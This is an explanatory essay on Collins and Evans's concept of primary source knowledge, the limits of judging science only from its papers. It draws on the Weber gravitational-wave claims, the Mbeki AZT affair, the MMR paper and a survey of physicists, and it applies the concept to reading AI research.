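# Reading AI research from the outside: primary source knowledge and its limits

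## What is primary source knowledge?

Primary source knowledge is what a person learns about a scientific field by reading its research papers without taking part in the field. The term comes from *Rethinking Expertise* (2007) by Harry Collins and Robert Evans, two Cardiff University sociologists who wanted to know how the public can use science before scientists agree. They argued that such reading can mislead, because a person may understand every line of a paper and still not know whether researchers on the subject take it seriously.

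A reporter has an afternoon to write about a new AI preprint (a research paper made public before peer review, or without it). From the text she can learn which models the researchers tested, on how many problems, what they conclude and which weaknesses they admit. If a graph puzzles her, she can check the appendix or a statistics textbook. But she cannot learn from the paper whether other people in the area think the test measures anything, or whether they trust this group's earlier results. They may have had the same argument three years ago and got tired of it. Authors do not put that in their papers, and some do not know it.

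### Five ways of knowing a field

Collins and Evans divide knowledge of a specialism into five levels. The lowest is beer-mat knowledge, which means facts short enough to fit on a pub coaster and useful for answering quiz questions. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises*, a set of reading notes on the book, gives the example that knowing the rule for the bishop does not make anyone a chess player. "A language model predicts the next word" is a beer-mat fact about AI, because it is true enough but nobody could do anything with it.

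Popular understanding comes next, and people get it from serious journalism and popular books. Someone who has read a good book on gravitational waves, the ripples in space-time that Einstein's theory predicts, can explain roughly why a detector needs arms kilometres long. Popular understanding works well for settled science but badly where scientists still disagree, because a populariser has to leave most of the disagreement out.

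Primary source knowledge is what a reader gains by going past popular accounts and reading the journals. According to Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, this requires fluency in the language, a general education up to university level, some idea of how to use a library, and perseverance. A reporter can gain this kind of knowledge from a preprint by the end of the day.

Interactional expertise is fluency in a field's spoken language without the ability to do the field's work. People gain it through long contact with a field's members, above all in conversation. Collins is his own main example. He has followed gravitational-wave physicists for more than forty years, and for about a decade from the mid-1990s he went to most of their conferences. By the late 1990s he could hold technical conversations with them, though he had never built apparatus or done a calculation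 for the field. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) includes part of an argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, then director of LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, about whether Barish's team had learned enough about noise from a 40-metre prototype to build machines a hundred times longer.

Contributory expertise, the highest level, is the ability to do the work and add to it. A physicist who designs mirror suspensions for a detector has it, as does a researcher who trains a new kind of model and gets it to work.

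A person's occupation does not determine their level of expertise. The National Association of Scholars' review *Rethinking Expertise, by Harry Collins and Robert Evans* includes specialist journalists among its examples of interactional experts, along with sociologists and peer reviewers. A reporter who has spent ten years attending AI conferences may know the field in a way that a colleague on the general news desk does not, even if both read the same paper. This advantage may not last, because Collins and Evans suspect that a person's command of a field's language weakens without fresh contact, though they say the idea still needs testing.

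### What papers leave out

The main break in the ladder is between primary source knowledge and interactional expertise, and it is due to tacit knowledge, which people use but have not put into words and sometimes cannot. Native English speakers, for example, put adjectives in the right order, but most cannot state the rule. Everyone has a great deal of this everyday kind, which Collins and Evans call ubiquitous tacit knowledge, and a person needs no other kind to collect beer-mat facts, read popular books or work through a journal. Interactional and contributory experts also have the tacit knowledge of the field itself, which they got from the people in it.

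Long before the ladder, Collins followed laboratories that were trying to copy a newly designed laser. He reported in *Changing Order* (1985) that no scientist managed it from written sources alone, and that everyone who got a laser working had picked up something essential from personal contact. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) again stressed personal contact, this time for measurements on sapphire that Russian scientists had made twenty years earlier and that others had spent years trying to repeat.

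Those two cases concern craft skills, such as building a laser, which the reporter does not need. She lacks domain-specific discrimination, the insider's ability to tell which papers and people the field takes seriously. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, describe it as the skill of making social judgements about fellow scientists and using them to reach technical ones. They reprint a list of the grounds on which gravitational-wave physicists weighed one another's results, including faith in a former working partner's honesty, an experimenter's history of failures, "inside information", the prestige of the university, and nationality. Some of these look like plain prejudice, and an outsider could fairly ask why anyone would want to copy them. Collins, Evans and Weinel do not defend every item, but they argue that scientists do settle disputes this way and that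 a person has to join the community to learn how.

In *Spot the physicist*, a Physics World review of a book by two sociologists, the reviewer thought the book put too much weight on talk. The reviewer argued that a physicist from another field would referee a gravitational-wave paper better than a sociologist who could talk fluently about the subject, because doing physics teaches a person to handle data and instruments. That seems right when the paper's fault is in the physics. It is less clear that general training in physics lets a person judge a paper's standing, meaning how seriously the field takes it at a given time.

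*A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge* (Collins, Reyes-Galindo and Ginsparg, 2017) gives an example from Luis Reyes-Galindo's earlier career as a physicist. He and his co-authors had cited a 1978 paper on the pressure that sound exerts. It was published in a highly ranked acoustics journal and had been cited many times, and the senior co-author, who had published several acoustics papers, had read and approved it. Then a referee told them that the paper belonged to "a silly polemic" of the 1970s and that citing it might start the silliness again, so they replaced the reference. The case illustrates how a physicist with publications in the area can read a paper and see nothing wrong with it. It doesn't show how common this is, and the evidence for the paper's poor reputation is one referee's opinion, as Collins and colleagues admit.

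### The argument in steps

The case against relying on papers alone runs as follows.

1. A field's literature contains conflicting claims, and the claims that insiders have dropped stay in print beside the ones they have kept.
2. Insiders settle many of these conflicts by an informal judgement of who and what is credible.
3. They pass that judgement on mostly by talking, and seldom publish it.
4. A person who reads only the papers therefore cannot recover it.

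The scientific literature contains conflicting claims. Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel prizes, later published papers claiming that high doses of vitamin C cure cancer. Collins and colleagues recall that very few scientists took the claim seriously, but the papers are still in the literature under a famous name.

Informal judgement needs more defence, since most people expect scientists to settle disputes by experiment. Collins argues in the 2011 working paper *Rejecting knowledge claims* that experiments rarely do so. A determined scientist can always find grounds for rejecting a refutation, and nobody has time to resolve every doubt, so at some point the others stop listening. Joseph Weber, who founded the search for gravitational waves, was still publishing claims about them in 1996, some twenty years after most of his colleagues had stopped believing him.

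The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise about talk. Print carries some traces of what insiders think, such as the "Comments on X" and replies that journals sometimes publish, but Collins and colleagues call such hints rare. Journal style hides much of the rest. Scientists write in an impersonal voice that makes the reader feel like a witness to the experiment, and even scientists whom everybody ignores write this way.

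The hints may be rarer in some fields than in others, though. If researchers in a field argued mostly in public and in writing, a patient outsider could pick up much of what physicists learn in private conversation. The conclusion would then be only that outsiders usually do not bother to recover this knowledge, not that they cannot. Collins's evidence comes mainly from a physics community that talked a great deal in private, so it does not settle the question for other fields.

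### Credibility and truth

Collins and colleagues say repeatedly that they are discussing whether experts find a paper credible, not whether it is true, and they expect scientists whose papers are ignored to go on hoping for vindication. This restriction goes back to *Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), where Collins and Evans took up a problem that their own discipline had created. Sociologists had made it much harder to say that people should trust scientists because scientists have special access to the truth. Collins and Evans therefore looked to expertise and experience, rather than truth, for a reason to value a scientist's advice above a neighbour's.

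Another reason is practical. Scientists can wait until a dispute is settled, but a health minister with a drug to approve or an editor with a six o'clock deadline cannot. Collins and colleagues argue that the only resource available to people in that position is credibility among the experts. "Only" is a strong word, but it is hard to name a better resource that works as quickly.

In his 2011 paper, Collins borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls to argue that people can settle research policy before the science is settled. A physicist had published an article arguing that LIGO and detectors like it could never work, and none of the ten gravitational-wave physicists who answered Collins's survey meant to study it further. In the thought experiment, the physicist who wrote the article has to set research policy without knowing whether he is himself or one of the people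 ignoring him. Collins thinks that even this man would leave the detector programme alone, and that he could do so without giving up his own physics, even if later work vindicated it.

Accepting the experts' judgment of what is credible does not oblige anyone to do what they recommend. A government may overrule them because a treatment costs too much, or for any other political reason it is prepared to defend. Collins and colleagues ask only that it not misstate what the experts think. They criticize Thabo Mbeki for doing so. He was the South African president who in 1999 told his parliament to read on the internet about the dangers of an AIDS drug.

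It is not always clear whose credibility counts. The reviewer for American Scientist (2008) objected that the scheme makes sense when a problem plainly belongs to one specialty, but fits much less well when several specialties claim it. In the American lawsuits over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, judges had to decide whether to hear epidemiologists, animal experimenters or structural chemists before they could ask what "the experts" believed. This does not defeat the argument about papers, because someone who had only read the papers would be no better off in such a case. But it does make insider knowledge worth less when the insiders belong to different camps.

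### Content errors and standing errors

An outsider can get a paper wrong in two ways. A content error is a misreading that careful study of the text would have prevented, such as reporting that a model solved 60% of the problems when the paper gives that figure for the best of ten attempts. A standing error is a misjudgement that comes from not knowing how people in the field regard the work, which a reader could not have learned from the text. For example, a reporter might describe a test of reasoning accurately but present the result as important, unaware that researchers gave up on that test two years ago.

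Only standing errors support Collins and Evans, because a reader can fix a content error by reading more slowly or learning more statistics, without knowing anyone in the field. Collins and colleagues draw much the same distinction when discussing the 1998 *Lancet* paper by Andrew Wakefield and others, which set off the scare over autism and the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. In their view, the paper offered no evidence of a link with the vaccine, and even a casual look would have shown this. Most journalists did not look. An expert who did not know the history, by contrast, would have found nothing to object to in the 1978 acoustics paper.

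Some mistakes are harder to classify. A reporter may not know that someone in the field has already published a verdict on a paper, in a rebuttal or a blog post. She could not have learned this from the paper itself, so her mistake is a standing error, but it supports Collins only weakly because another hour of reading would have corrected it. An outsider who champions a paper that every specialist ignores has also misjudged its standing, even if the paper proves correct. For each AI case in later sections, the test is whether closer reading of the same text would have prevented the mistake.

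Those cases come from three kinds of source. Preprints appear mostly on arXiv, a server whose moderators screen submissions for interest and relevance but do not peer-review them. AI laboratories, and the outside organisations that evaluate their models, post results on their own websites and decide for themselves what to include. On forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, professional researchers and amateurs argue about the risks of AI in long essays that look similar regardless of who wrote them.

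## What do the cases of Joseph Weber and Thabo Mbeki show?

Collins's argument rests mostly on two cases. One is a series of physics papers by Joseph Weber that looked respectable but that almost nobody in his field believed. The other is the refusal of Thabo Mbeki's government to give an AIDS drug to pregnant women. There is good evidence of what insiders thought of Weber's papers, but nobody is known to have been harmed by trusting them. In South Africa a great many people were harmed, but it is hard to say how much of that harm came from reading research from the outside.

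### Weber's bars

A gravitational wave slightly stretches and squeezes whatever it passes through. According to *Bars and Measures* (Bartusiak, 2000), waves from two black holes merging at the centre of our galaxy would change the length of a metre-long rod on Earth by about a thousandth of the width of a proton. Weber, an electrical engineer turned physicist at the University of Maryland, thought he could detect this with a solid aluminium cylinder. A wave of the right frequency would make the cylinder ring like a gong, and it would keep ringing after the wave had passed. Crystals fixed round its middle would turn the vibration into a voltage.

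The atoms in a bar also jostle all the time, so Weber could learn little from a single bar. He ran one in Maryland and another about 700 miles away, near Chicago. Each was five feet long and weighed about 3,100 pounds. A wave from space should shake both bars, while a passing truck would shake only one, so he counted a coincidence whenever the two signals rose above a set level within 0.44 seconds of each other.

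Some coincidences would happen by chance. To estimate how many, Weber delayed one bar's signal and counted again. Chance coincidences should be about as common with the delay as without it, but those caused by a wave should disappear. His count fell when he added the delay. In June 1969, after the bars had shared 17 significant events in 81 days, he told a conference in Cincinnati that he had seen gravitational waves, and the audience applauded.

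Within a year at least ten other groups were building detectors or planning to. They found nothing. A team in Munich and Frascati copied Weber's design closely, expected a pulse a day and saw none in 150 days of running. Theorists also objected that if the pulses came from the centre of the galaxy, as Weber said, each one meant that roughly a Sun's worth of mass had turned into gravitational waves. At that rate the galaxy would have used up its mass long ago.

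Critics then found mistakes in Weber's analysis. An error in his computer program had produced false coincidences. He had also reported matches with a detector in Rochester, New York, without noticing that the two laboratories set their clocks differently, so the records he compared were four hours apart. Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist, confronted him with this at a meeting in June 1974. The two men approached each other with clenched fists, and the moderator raised his cane to keep them apart.

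Collins drove across America in 1972 interviewing the physicists involved, and went back in 1975 to ask again. In *Gravity's Ghost* (2011), he writes that by about 1975 no one believed that Weber had seen the waves. "No one" is a slight exaggeration. In the LIGO Newsletter (1999), Collins recalled visiting Weber in California nearly twenty years after the field had dismissed him, and finding him hard at work with a few supporters.

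This collapse supports Collins's argument less than it might seem to, because so much of the case against Weber was in print. Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, an essay on his later work, lists what the critics had done by then. They had exchanged data and programs, tried Weber's preferred method of analysis on their own records, and fed pulses of known energy into their bars to make sure they could detect them. Weber's system could not detect such pulses. A stubborn outsider with a good library could have worked out in 1975 that Weber was probably wrong. This became harder later, once physicists had made up their minds and stopped discussing the question.

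### The papers after 1975

Weber kept publishing, and in papers from 1976 and 1977 he answered his critics in detail, with new evidence that his result did not depend on where he set the threshold for a pulse. Collins found that other authors had cited each of these papers only once. Nautilus corrects this to seven citations in total by 1981, none very positive, but agrees that no one tried to answer Weber's defence.

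A 1982 paper compared Weber's records with those of a supercooled bar in Rome over nine days in July 1978. The two bars had more coincidences than chance predicted, by about 3.6 standard deviations. But the effect showed up clearly in only the first of three periods, and the paper also reported excesses of similar size at time delays between the records that no real wave could have produced. Weber announced a confirmation, while his Italian co-authors would only call it a background of unknown origin. The field ignored the paper. Because the paper included these results, a reader who followed the numbers closely could have seen how thin the evidence was.

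The supernova paper of 1989 is a better test. On 23 February 1987 light reached Earth from a star that had exploded in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy close to ours. The most sensitive bars were all shut down for upgrades, but two old room-temperature ones were running, Weber's and one belonging to physicists from Rome. Their operators and the team running a neutrino detector under Mont Blanc jointly reported that the two bars had registered pulses simultaneously, at roughly the time the Mont Blanc detector caught a burst of neutrinos. (Neutrinos are particles that pour out of a collapsing star and pass through almost everything.) Weber and the Italians put the odds of this happening by chance at between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000.

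On the accepted theory, bars this insensitive could have responded only if the explosion had turned about 2,400 times the mass of the Sun entirely into gravitational waves, and no star is nearly that heavy. The timing was also odd, because detectors in America and Japan recorded their neutrinos about four and a half hours after Mont Blanc did.

An outsider could see the first problem by reading the paper. The Maryland and Rome teams gave the figure of 2,400 solar masses, called it abnormal and left their observations without an interpretation. But an outsider could not tell from the text alone what to make of this. The teams suggested that new physics might be needed, and a reader with no other information might well have agreed and thought this one of the discoveries of the century. Insiders had stopped trusting Weber's observations, and they thought little better of the Italians, who had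 supported him and had announced other results that nobody believed. Some also knew that *Physical Review* had rejected the paper before an Italian journal, *Il Nuovo Cimento*, accepted it, which readers could not have learned from the published version.

An outsider could also have found out that *Physical Review* published a critique of the paper it had rejected and then, as Collins and colleagues report, refused to publish a response. Anyone who looked for replies to the 1989 paper would have found a hostile one in a leading journal. This was a strange way to treat a claim that hardly any specialist took seriously, and the explanation has to do with who else might read it.

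### Inner and outer audiences

A scientific paper has an inner audience of a few dozen or a few hundred specialists who know the author, were at the last conference and have heard the gossip. Its outer audience is everyone else who might act on it, including physicists in other fields, officials, journalists and politicians.

By the 1980s specialists needed no rebuttal of Weber. Collins writes in the summary of *Tantalus and the Aliens* (1999) that the arguments with Weber had moved out of the journals into conferences and less formal settings, as is normal when a controversy matures. Yet between about 1985 and 1995 prominent physicists attacked Weber's papers in prestigious journals. Collins attributes this partly to LIGO, whose supporters were fighting for its funding and worried that members of Congress would get the wrong impression. A congressman who thought Weber's aluminium bar had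 already detected gravitational waves might reasonably ask why the country needed an expensive new observatory. According to Collins and colleagues, at least one article that cites the supernova paper was written only to reduce that paper's credibility with a wider public.

In 1984 Weber proposed that the atoms in a bar respond to a gravitational wave all together, which would make his bars about a billion times more sensitive than anyone else supposed. He applied the same idea to neutrinos. Other physicists calculated that the force neutrinos exert on a crystal grows in proportion to N, the number of atoms in it. Weber calculated that it grows with N squared, which would let a sapphire small enough to hold in the hand replace a tank of 100,000 gallons of cleaning fluid as a neutrino detector. He also reported experiments in which such a detector seemed to work.

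Nautilus describes seven theoretical replies to Weber's claim from 1986 and 1987 and two later experiments. One, published in 1992, found no force in 22 runs, with an uncertainty 330 times smaller than the effect total scattering would have had. The other, in 1994, put any force at no more than 1/530 of what Weber claimed. The 1992 experimenters explained that potentially important experiments ought to be repeated whether or not anyone understands the results. That is an ordinary scientific motive, unrelated to Congress. So worry about outsiders explains some of the printed criticism of Weber, probably including most of what physicists wrote about the supernova, but not all of it.

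This is still a problem for readers outside the field, because insiders publish a rebuttal of a discredited paper only if they find the paper interesting or fear what outsiders will do with it.

### The 1996 paper

In the mid-1990s Weber got a $10,000 grant from NASA to compare data from his bars with a satellite's record of gamma-ray bursts, brief flashes of very energetic radiation from space. He used the money to pay a young physicist, Bronislav Radak, who knew little about gravitational waves and so could process the data without knowing what result to hope for. Of 80 bursts, 20 came within half a second of a pulse from the larger bar. Weber put the odds against coincidence at 600,000 to one. He and Radak published this in *Il Nuovo Cimento* in 1996.

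If they were right, they deserved a Nobel Prize. Collins asked around the field in the late 1990s and could not find anyone who had read the paper. Nothing in the paper would put off a newcomer. Nearly twenty years later, Collins and colleagues ran it through the software arXiv uses to screen submissions, and it passed.

A reader who searches for objections to the 1996 paper and finds none cannot tell why there are none. Perhaps nobody could find a fault, the subject bored people, or everybody had given up on Weber twenty years before. Citations don't help much. By August 2015 the paper had eight, of which three were Collins's own discussions of it, one was by a journalist and one was by Weber's widow. That is few for a momentous discovery, but plenty of sound papers have fewer. Collins and colleagues looked at about 59,000 published papers in theoretical high-energy physics and found that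 11% had never been cited by anyone except their own authors.

The journal is also an uncertain guide to a paper's quality. *Wired by Weber* (Trimble, 2017), a memoir by Weber's widow, an astronomer, says that he published largely in low-prestige journals and conference proceedings late in his career. But she points out that he had done this once before, in 1953, with a paper on amplifying microwaves that some writers count as the first open description of the principle behind the laser. That paper appeared in a little-read journal because the journal's editor had also organised the conference where Weber gave the talk.

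Trimble says she suggested at the time that the programmer rerun the comparison with deliberately wrong times for the gamma-ray bursts, in case something in the processing was creating matches. If anyone tried it, she never saw a result. A good experimentalist from another field might have suggested the same check after reading the paper, so general scientific training would have been some protection here, even without contact with gravitational wave researchers.

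Bartusiak's chapter comes from a popular book published in 2000, in which she says plainly that no one followed up the 1996 paper and that the rest of the community ignored Weber's work. Someone who had read only her book would have known more about the paper's standing than someone who had studied the paper itself, although Collins and Evans rank popular understanding one level below primary source knowledge. This fits their explanation well enough, since Bartusiak had interviewed the physicists. But it means that an outsider can sometimes learn the insiders' opinion second-hand, without years of immersion, if a writer has collected it.

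Researchers still discuss the claims. In *Correlation of Gravitational Waves–Neutrino Detectors*, Buccella, Pallottino and colleagues (2020) studied in more detail the match between the bar detectors and the neutrinos from the 1987 supernova. By then LIGO had detected gravitational waves, in September 2015, with a quite different kind of instrument.

The Weber papers show that a competent text could badly mislead an outsider, but not that one ever did. The closest example is an imaginary congressman who LIGO's supporters worried might be misled. For a real reader with power, Collins and his colleagues turn to Thabo Mbeki in South Africa.

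### AZT and the South African parliament

AZT is a drug that stops HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, from copying itself. American regulators approved it in 1987 after one double-blind trial, when patients had no other treatment for HIV. The early doses were high and the side effects could be severe. *Duesberg, Mbeki and AZT* (de Saille, 2017), a case study written for science advisers, reports that some patients' bone marrow was so badly affected that they needed transfusions. For three years, a large European trial called Concorde followed 1,749 people who had HIV but few or no symptoms, and it found that AZT did not slow the disease. Other researchers found that much lower doses worked. By 1994, researchers had also published evidence that the drug could stop a mother from passing the virus to her baby.

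Campaigners wanted South Africa's public hospitals to offer AZT for that purpose. On 28 October 1999 Mbeki, who had become president that year, told the second chamber of parliament why his government was worried. He mentioned lawsuits against AZT in three countries, but this seems to have been a mistake, and he did not bring them up again. His main reason was "a large volume of scientific literature" alleging that the drug was toxic enough to endanger health. He had asked the health minister to look into it, and he urged the members to read this literature for themselves on the internet.

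Mbeki took his own advice. *Thabo Mbeki, HIV/AIDS and bogus scientific controversies* (Weinel, 2009) quotes him telling a panel of AIDS advisers in May 2000 that he had ploughed through piles of documents with dictionaries all around him. When he didn't understand a word, he phoned the health minister, who was a doctor.

The literature on AZT's toxicity was real. Anthony Brink, a South African lawyer, says his manuscript against AZT first moved Mbeki to investigate the drug. In *Martin Weinel's critique of Mbeki*, Brink quotes a 1995 review in *Nature Medicine* of the damage that drugs of this type can do to blood, muscle, heart, liver and nerves. He also quotes a *Lancet* article, published a month before the speech, whose authors thought these drugs were much more toxic than they had previously believed.

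The policy question was whether a short course of antiretroviral drugs would do a pregnant woman and her baby more good than harm. Weinel reports that the vast majority of specialists in 1999 had no doubt that the benefits far outweighed the risks. De Saille says the drugs were given to the mother during childbirth and to the baby for several weeks afterwards. She reports good success in preventing infection, with some risk of abnormalities if the mother took AZT earlier in the pregnancy.

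Part of Mbeki's mistake was therefore a content error. Anyone can learn from the report of the Concorde trial that its patients took 1,000 milligrams a day and that it lasted three years. A careful reader would have asked whether its results applied to a few weeks' treatment around a birth, and would have looked for studies of pregnant women, which had been in print for five years.

Careful reading was not enough to judge other papers. In June 1999 Eleni Papadopulos-Eleopulos and her colleagues published a long review in a medical journal, arguing that AZT could not act against HIV at all. Mbeki gave copies to several prominent scientists. Brink praises the review and complains that AIDS specialists "just look the other way", which shows that the review had no standing among them. A layman with a dictionary could not have learned that from the review itself. Collins and colleagues say that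 papers like this were out of date and that anyone immersed in the field would have known it.

Some of this was public knowledge, though. The best-known scientist who denied that HIV causes AIDS was Peter Duesberg, a Berkeley biologist who had made his name studying viruses and cancer. In 1994 *Science*, a widely read journal, reviewed his claims, interviewed experts on both sides and concluded that the weight of evidence was against him. Mbeki could have learned the field's opinion of Duesberg without meeting an AIDS researcher.

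### How many people were harmed?

Estimates of the harm run from 10,000 to more than 300,000, mainly because they count different things. Collins and colleagues write of 10,000 avoidable deaths, but they introduce the number with "it has been said" and give no source. Weinel cites a 2008 study by Pride Chigwedere and others for his figure of about 35,000 babies infected with HIV between 2000 and 2005. De Saille cites the same study for about 330,000 deaths from lack of adequate treatment in those years, and notes that Mbeki and others dispute that number.

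The largest figure covers a much wider policy than the one Mbeki was discussing in October 1999, because it includes adults with AIDS who went without any antiretroviral drugs. The two smaller figures might describe the same children, since 10,000 deaths would be a little under a third of 35,000 infections, but we can't check this without knowing where the 10,000 came from. The number of infected babies is the right one for Collins's argument, but it is an upper limit, because it counts every infection that resulted from the delay, whatever the government's reasons for delaying.

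### Was reading to blame?

Weinel's earlier article, *Primary source knowledge and technical decision-making* (2007), gives a simple causal account in which Mbeki read some papers on the toxicity of AZT and then decided to keep the drug out of public hospitals to protect babies.

The government may have decided not to provide AZT before it became concerned about the drug's toxicity. Gary Maartens, who ran an HIV unit in Cape Town, told a magazine less than two weeks after the speech that the government was singling out AZT to defend its decision not to provide it. Brink quotes this as an example of a specialist's arrogance, but it is also evidence from the time that the decision came first. De Saille reports that the African National Congress, Mbeki's party, refused to supply AZT because of the expense. If so, the toxicity papers gave the government a more respectable reason for its existing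 policy.

Mbeki also had help with his reading. De Saille says he came across Duesberg's work on the internet, while Brink says that his own manuscript started Mbeki's reading. The difference matters a good deal for the theory, although Weinel thinks it does not really matter. A president who reads what a campaigner has collected for him gets the campaigner's selection, and more reading might correct that.

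Mbeki also had the political aim of freeing South Africa from dependence on Western donors and finding local solutions to its problems. De Saille observes that the dissidents' work gave Mbeki a scientific basis for health policies that suited this aim.

The biggest difficulty for the theory is that people told Mbeki he was wrong. Within weeks of the speech, South African specialists were protesting in newspapers and journals. William Makgoba, the president of the country's Medical Research Council, told *Nature* that nothing he had read suggested withholding AZT. In 2000 Mbeki set up a 33-member advisory panel and gave about half the places to dissidents. A leading South African scientist told Weinel that these were more or less all the dissidents there were, while the other half was a small sample of everyone else. About 5,000 doctors then signed a declaration that HIV causes AIDS. The health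 minister called the declaration elitist, and the president's spokesman said it belonged in a dustbin.

Ignorance of the papers' standing might explain Mbeki's speech of October 1999, but not the years that followed, because by then he knew what the mainstream thought. Most of the babies in Weinel's figure caught the virus in those later years. His government began giving the drugs to pregnant women in 2002, under pressure from campaigners who took it to the Constitutional Court and won. In 2004 the cabinet approved treatment for patients with advanced disease, but officials obstructed it, and de Saille dates real change to 2009, after Mbeki had left office.

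So reading probably contributed little to the harm. Weinel's 2007 article also contains a more modest claim, that primary source knowledge "legitimated" Mbeki's presentation of maverick scientists as serious contributors to the debate. This is much easier to defend, because without the papers Mbeki would have had to argue about money or the West, and would have found it harder to claim that medical researchers were on his side.

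### Brink's reply

Brink answered Weinel's 2009 article at length, and his best point is about what Mbeki said. The president told parliament, correctly, that a literature existed "alleging" that AZT was dangerous, and he asked the health minister to find out whether the allegations were right. The matter then went to the Medicines Control Council, the body that licenses drugs. Brink sees nothing amateur in this, because Mbeki was a politician reporting a concern and referring it to the proper authority.

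Weinel had partly anticipated this. He accepts that Mbeki seems at first to be reporting what researchers had found, as a journalist might, but argues that Mbeki created a controversy by presenting a settled question as an open one. The speech supports both Weinel and Brink. Mbeki did ask for a review, but he also said it would be irresponsible not to heed the "dire warnings". If the government had followed the review with a prompt decision to supply the drug, Brink's description would be fairer.

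Brink also argues that the toxicity papers came from leading peer-reviewed journals and that nobody had called them untrustworthy. He is right about many of them. But a reliable paper on what AZT does to adults who take it for years cannot show that a short course is bad for babies. He then claims that AZT does not protect babies from HIV at all and that the specialists who recommend it are ignorant or bought. These claims are AIDS denial, and the medical evidence contradicts them.

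Brink is in some ways a purer example of primary source knowledge than Mbeki. He was a lawyer who had read so many papers on AZT that Duesberg joked he must be a molecular biologist in disguise. He was still badly wrong about the drug. But he knew what insiders thought of his favourite papers. He quotes one professor after another dismissing them, including one who called them "garbage", and takes this as proof that the professors had not done the reading.

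Collins recommends immersion for someone in Brink's position, but Brink knew how the specialists judged things and thought they were corrupt. Telling such a reader about a paper's standing doesn't help, because he has already decided that standing is worthless.

### The MMR paper

In both the AZT affair and the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, a few papers in medical journals frightened people away from a treatment that protected children. But the mistake over Wakefield's *Lancet* paper was a plain content error. According to Collins and colleagues, the paper's result came from a tiny sample and concerned only a possible link between autism and measles virus in the gut. The link to the combined vaccine was a later interpretation.

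The standing of Wakefield's paper was also much easier to discover than that of Weber's last paper, because the quarrel over it became famous and Google Scholar now labels it as retracted. By August 2015 it had been cited 2,142 times, compared with eight for Weber and Radak's, so a reader who relied on citations would have misjudged both papers. Reading them carefully would have corrected only the mistake about Wakefield's.

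## How do insiders decide which papers to ignore, and can outsiders copy them?

Weber's colleagues stopped reading him after years of quarrels that most of them remembered. But physicists also ignore papers by people they have never heard of, often after only a glance. Collins's evidence on how they do this, and whether anyone else could, comes mainly from a survey of ten gravitational-wave physicists and a test of the software that screens papers for arXiv. Both support a narrower conclusion than the one he draws.

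### The paper that said LIGO could not work

Near the end of 2010, a physicist to whom Collins gives the pseudonym John Clapham sent him a paper he had just published. LIGO looks for gravitational waves by sending laser light down long tubes with the air pumped out. Clapham argued that this could not detect them, because the effect on the light would appear only in a material such as glass and not in a vacuum. If he was right, a billion-dollar programme could never have succeeded. He worked in the physics department of an established university, and his paper had the usual equations and figures. A gravitational-wave physicist told Collins that it was professionally done.

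Collins emailed the paper to a dozen gravitational-wave physicists with a list of questions. He told them he wanted to know what they did when they came across papers like this, not whether the argument was valid. He asked them to treat it as if a colleague had sent it in everyday chat. Ten replied. Five held or had held prominent positions in the field, three were leading theorists, and two were more junior but well-established analysts.

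None of the ten had heard of the paper. One had heard of Clapham as one of a group of people who think special relativity is wrong. Two knew the journal, *Progress in Physics*, as a place to publish papers that could not pass ordinary peer review. Two planned to ask someone else's opinion, but none planned to study the paper further.

Their reasons were often about Clapham himself and the sources he relied on. Four complained that he cited himself too much and leaned on a few papers from the same obscure journals. A senior theorist said he had ignored articles of this kind since the mid-1990s. Some were uneasy about working this way, and one volunteered that he might be missing an unknown Einstein. Another thought Clapham could in principle have seen something everyone else had missed, but said it would take an enormous effort to find out.

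Only one respondent, another senior theorist, said he could dismiss the paper on purely technical grounds. He had once calculated how detectors like LIGO respond to gravitational waves, and his results disagreed with Clapham's. Collins doubts that even this objection was purely technical, because the calculation assumed what Clapham was disputing.

This count of one understates how scientific the replies were. Several other respondents gave reasons from physics: many experiments had shown that light travels at the same speed in every direction, Clapham had quoted the classic experiments selectively, and the effects he described would have turned up elsewhere by now. Collins treats these replies as signs that physicists are tired of attacks on relativity. But the experiments are in textbooks, and a physics graduate who had never met a gravitational-wave researcher could have raised the same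 objections.

Ten people is a small sample. Collins argues that a field with a common language doesn't need careful sampling, because any member can speak for the shared view, and he says the replies sounded alike after the first couple. That is reasonable for a claim that almost nobody in the field believes, but it would be risky for a paper that divided the field. A bigger limitation is that he asked about only one paper, and it had many warning signs. Collins published a journal version of the survey as *Rejecting knowledge claims inside and outside science* (2014), and *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) uses the survey to contrast scientists with language models.

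### Eight things the physicists used

Collins sorted what the physicists had relied on into eight components.

1. Their training had turned their attention towards some papers and away from others.
2. They noticed things about the style that are hard to put into words.
3. They had never heard of the journal.
4. They had never heard of the author.
5. They had never come across this article or similar ones by the same author.
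6. The author had little record of scientific accomplishment.
7. The journal and the paper were "incestuous", with the same few people writing for it and citing one another.
8. The paper was a typical attack on relativity, and such attacks were past their sell-by date.

He then asked which of these he could have used himself. He is not a physicist, but he had known the field since 1972, so he reasoned that a clue he could not use would not help people with less experience. He decided he could have used only the last.

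Insiders filter out papers mostly through reading habits that outsiders don't have. One physicist told Collins that he kept a folder of about 800 papers he would like to read if he had time, and never looked at very good papers slightly outside his daily work. Clapham's paper would almost certainly never have reached any of the ten if Collins had not sent it. A member of the public searching the internet for doubts about LIGO has no such habits to filter it out.

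Style fits Collins's argument less well. One respondent called the abstract of Clapham's paper "completely nutty" because it protested too much, and Collins could not pick up such clues. But Collins and colleagues later found that arXiv's screening software, which uses only patterns of words, would have flagged the paper. So at least some of what made it look wrong was in the text, even if a human outsider would have trouble seeing it.

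Not having heard of an article, its author or its journal is strong evidence against the article if you're a specialist, but not if you're an outsider. As an invented example, suppose a specialist has heard of 90% of the people who do serious work on detectors and 10% of the people whose writing about detectors nobody takes seriously. She fails to recognise 10% of the first group and 90% of the second, so when she doesn't recognise an author, the odds that the author isn't serious go up by a factor of nine. An outsider who has heard of 1% of each group fails to recognise 99% of both, so the odds don't change. Collins makes the same point when he says that an outsider doesn't know whom he ought to have heard of.

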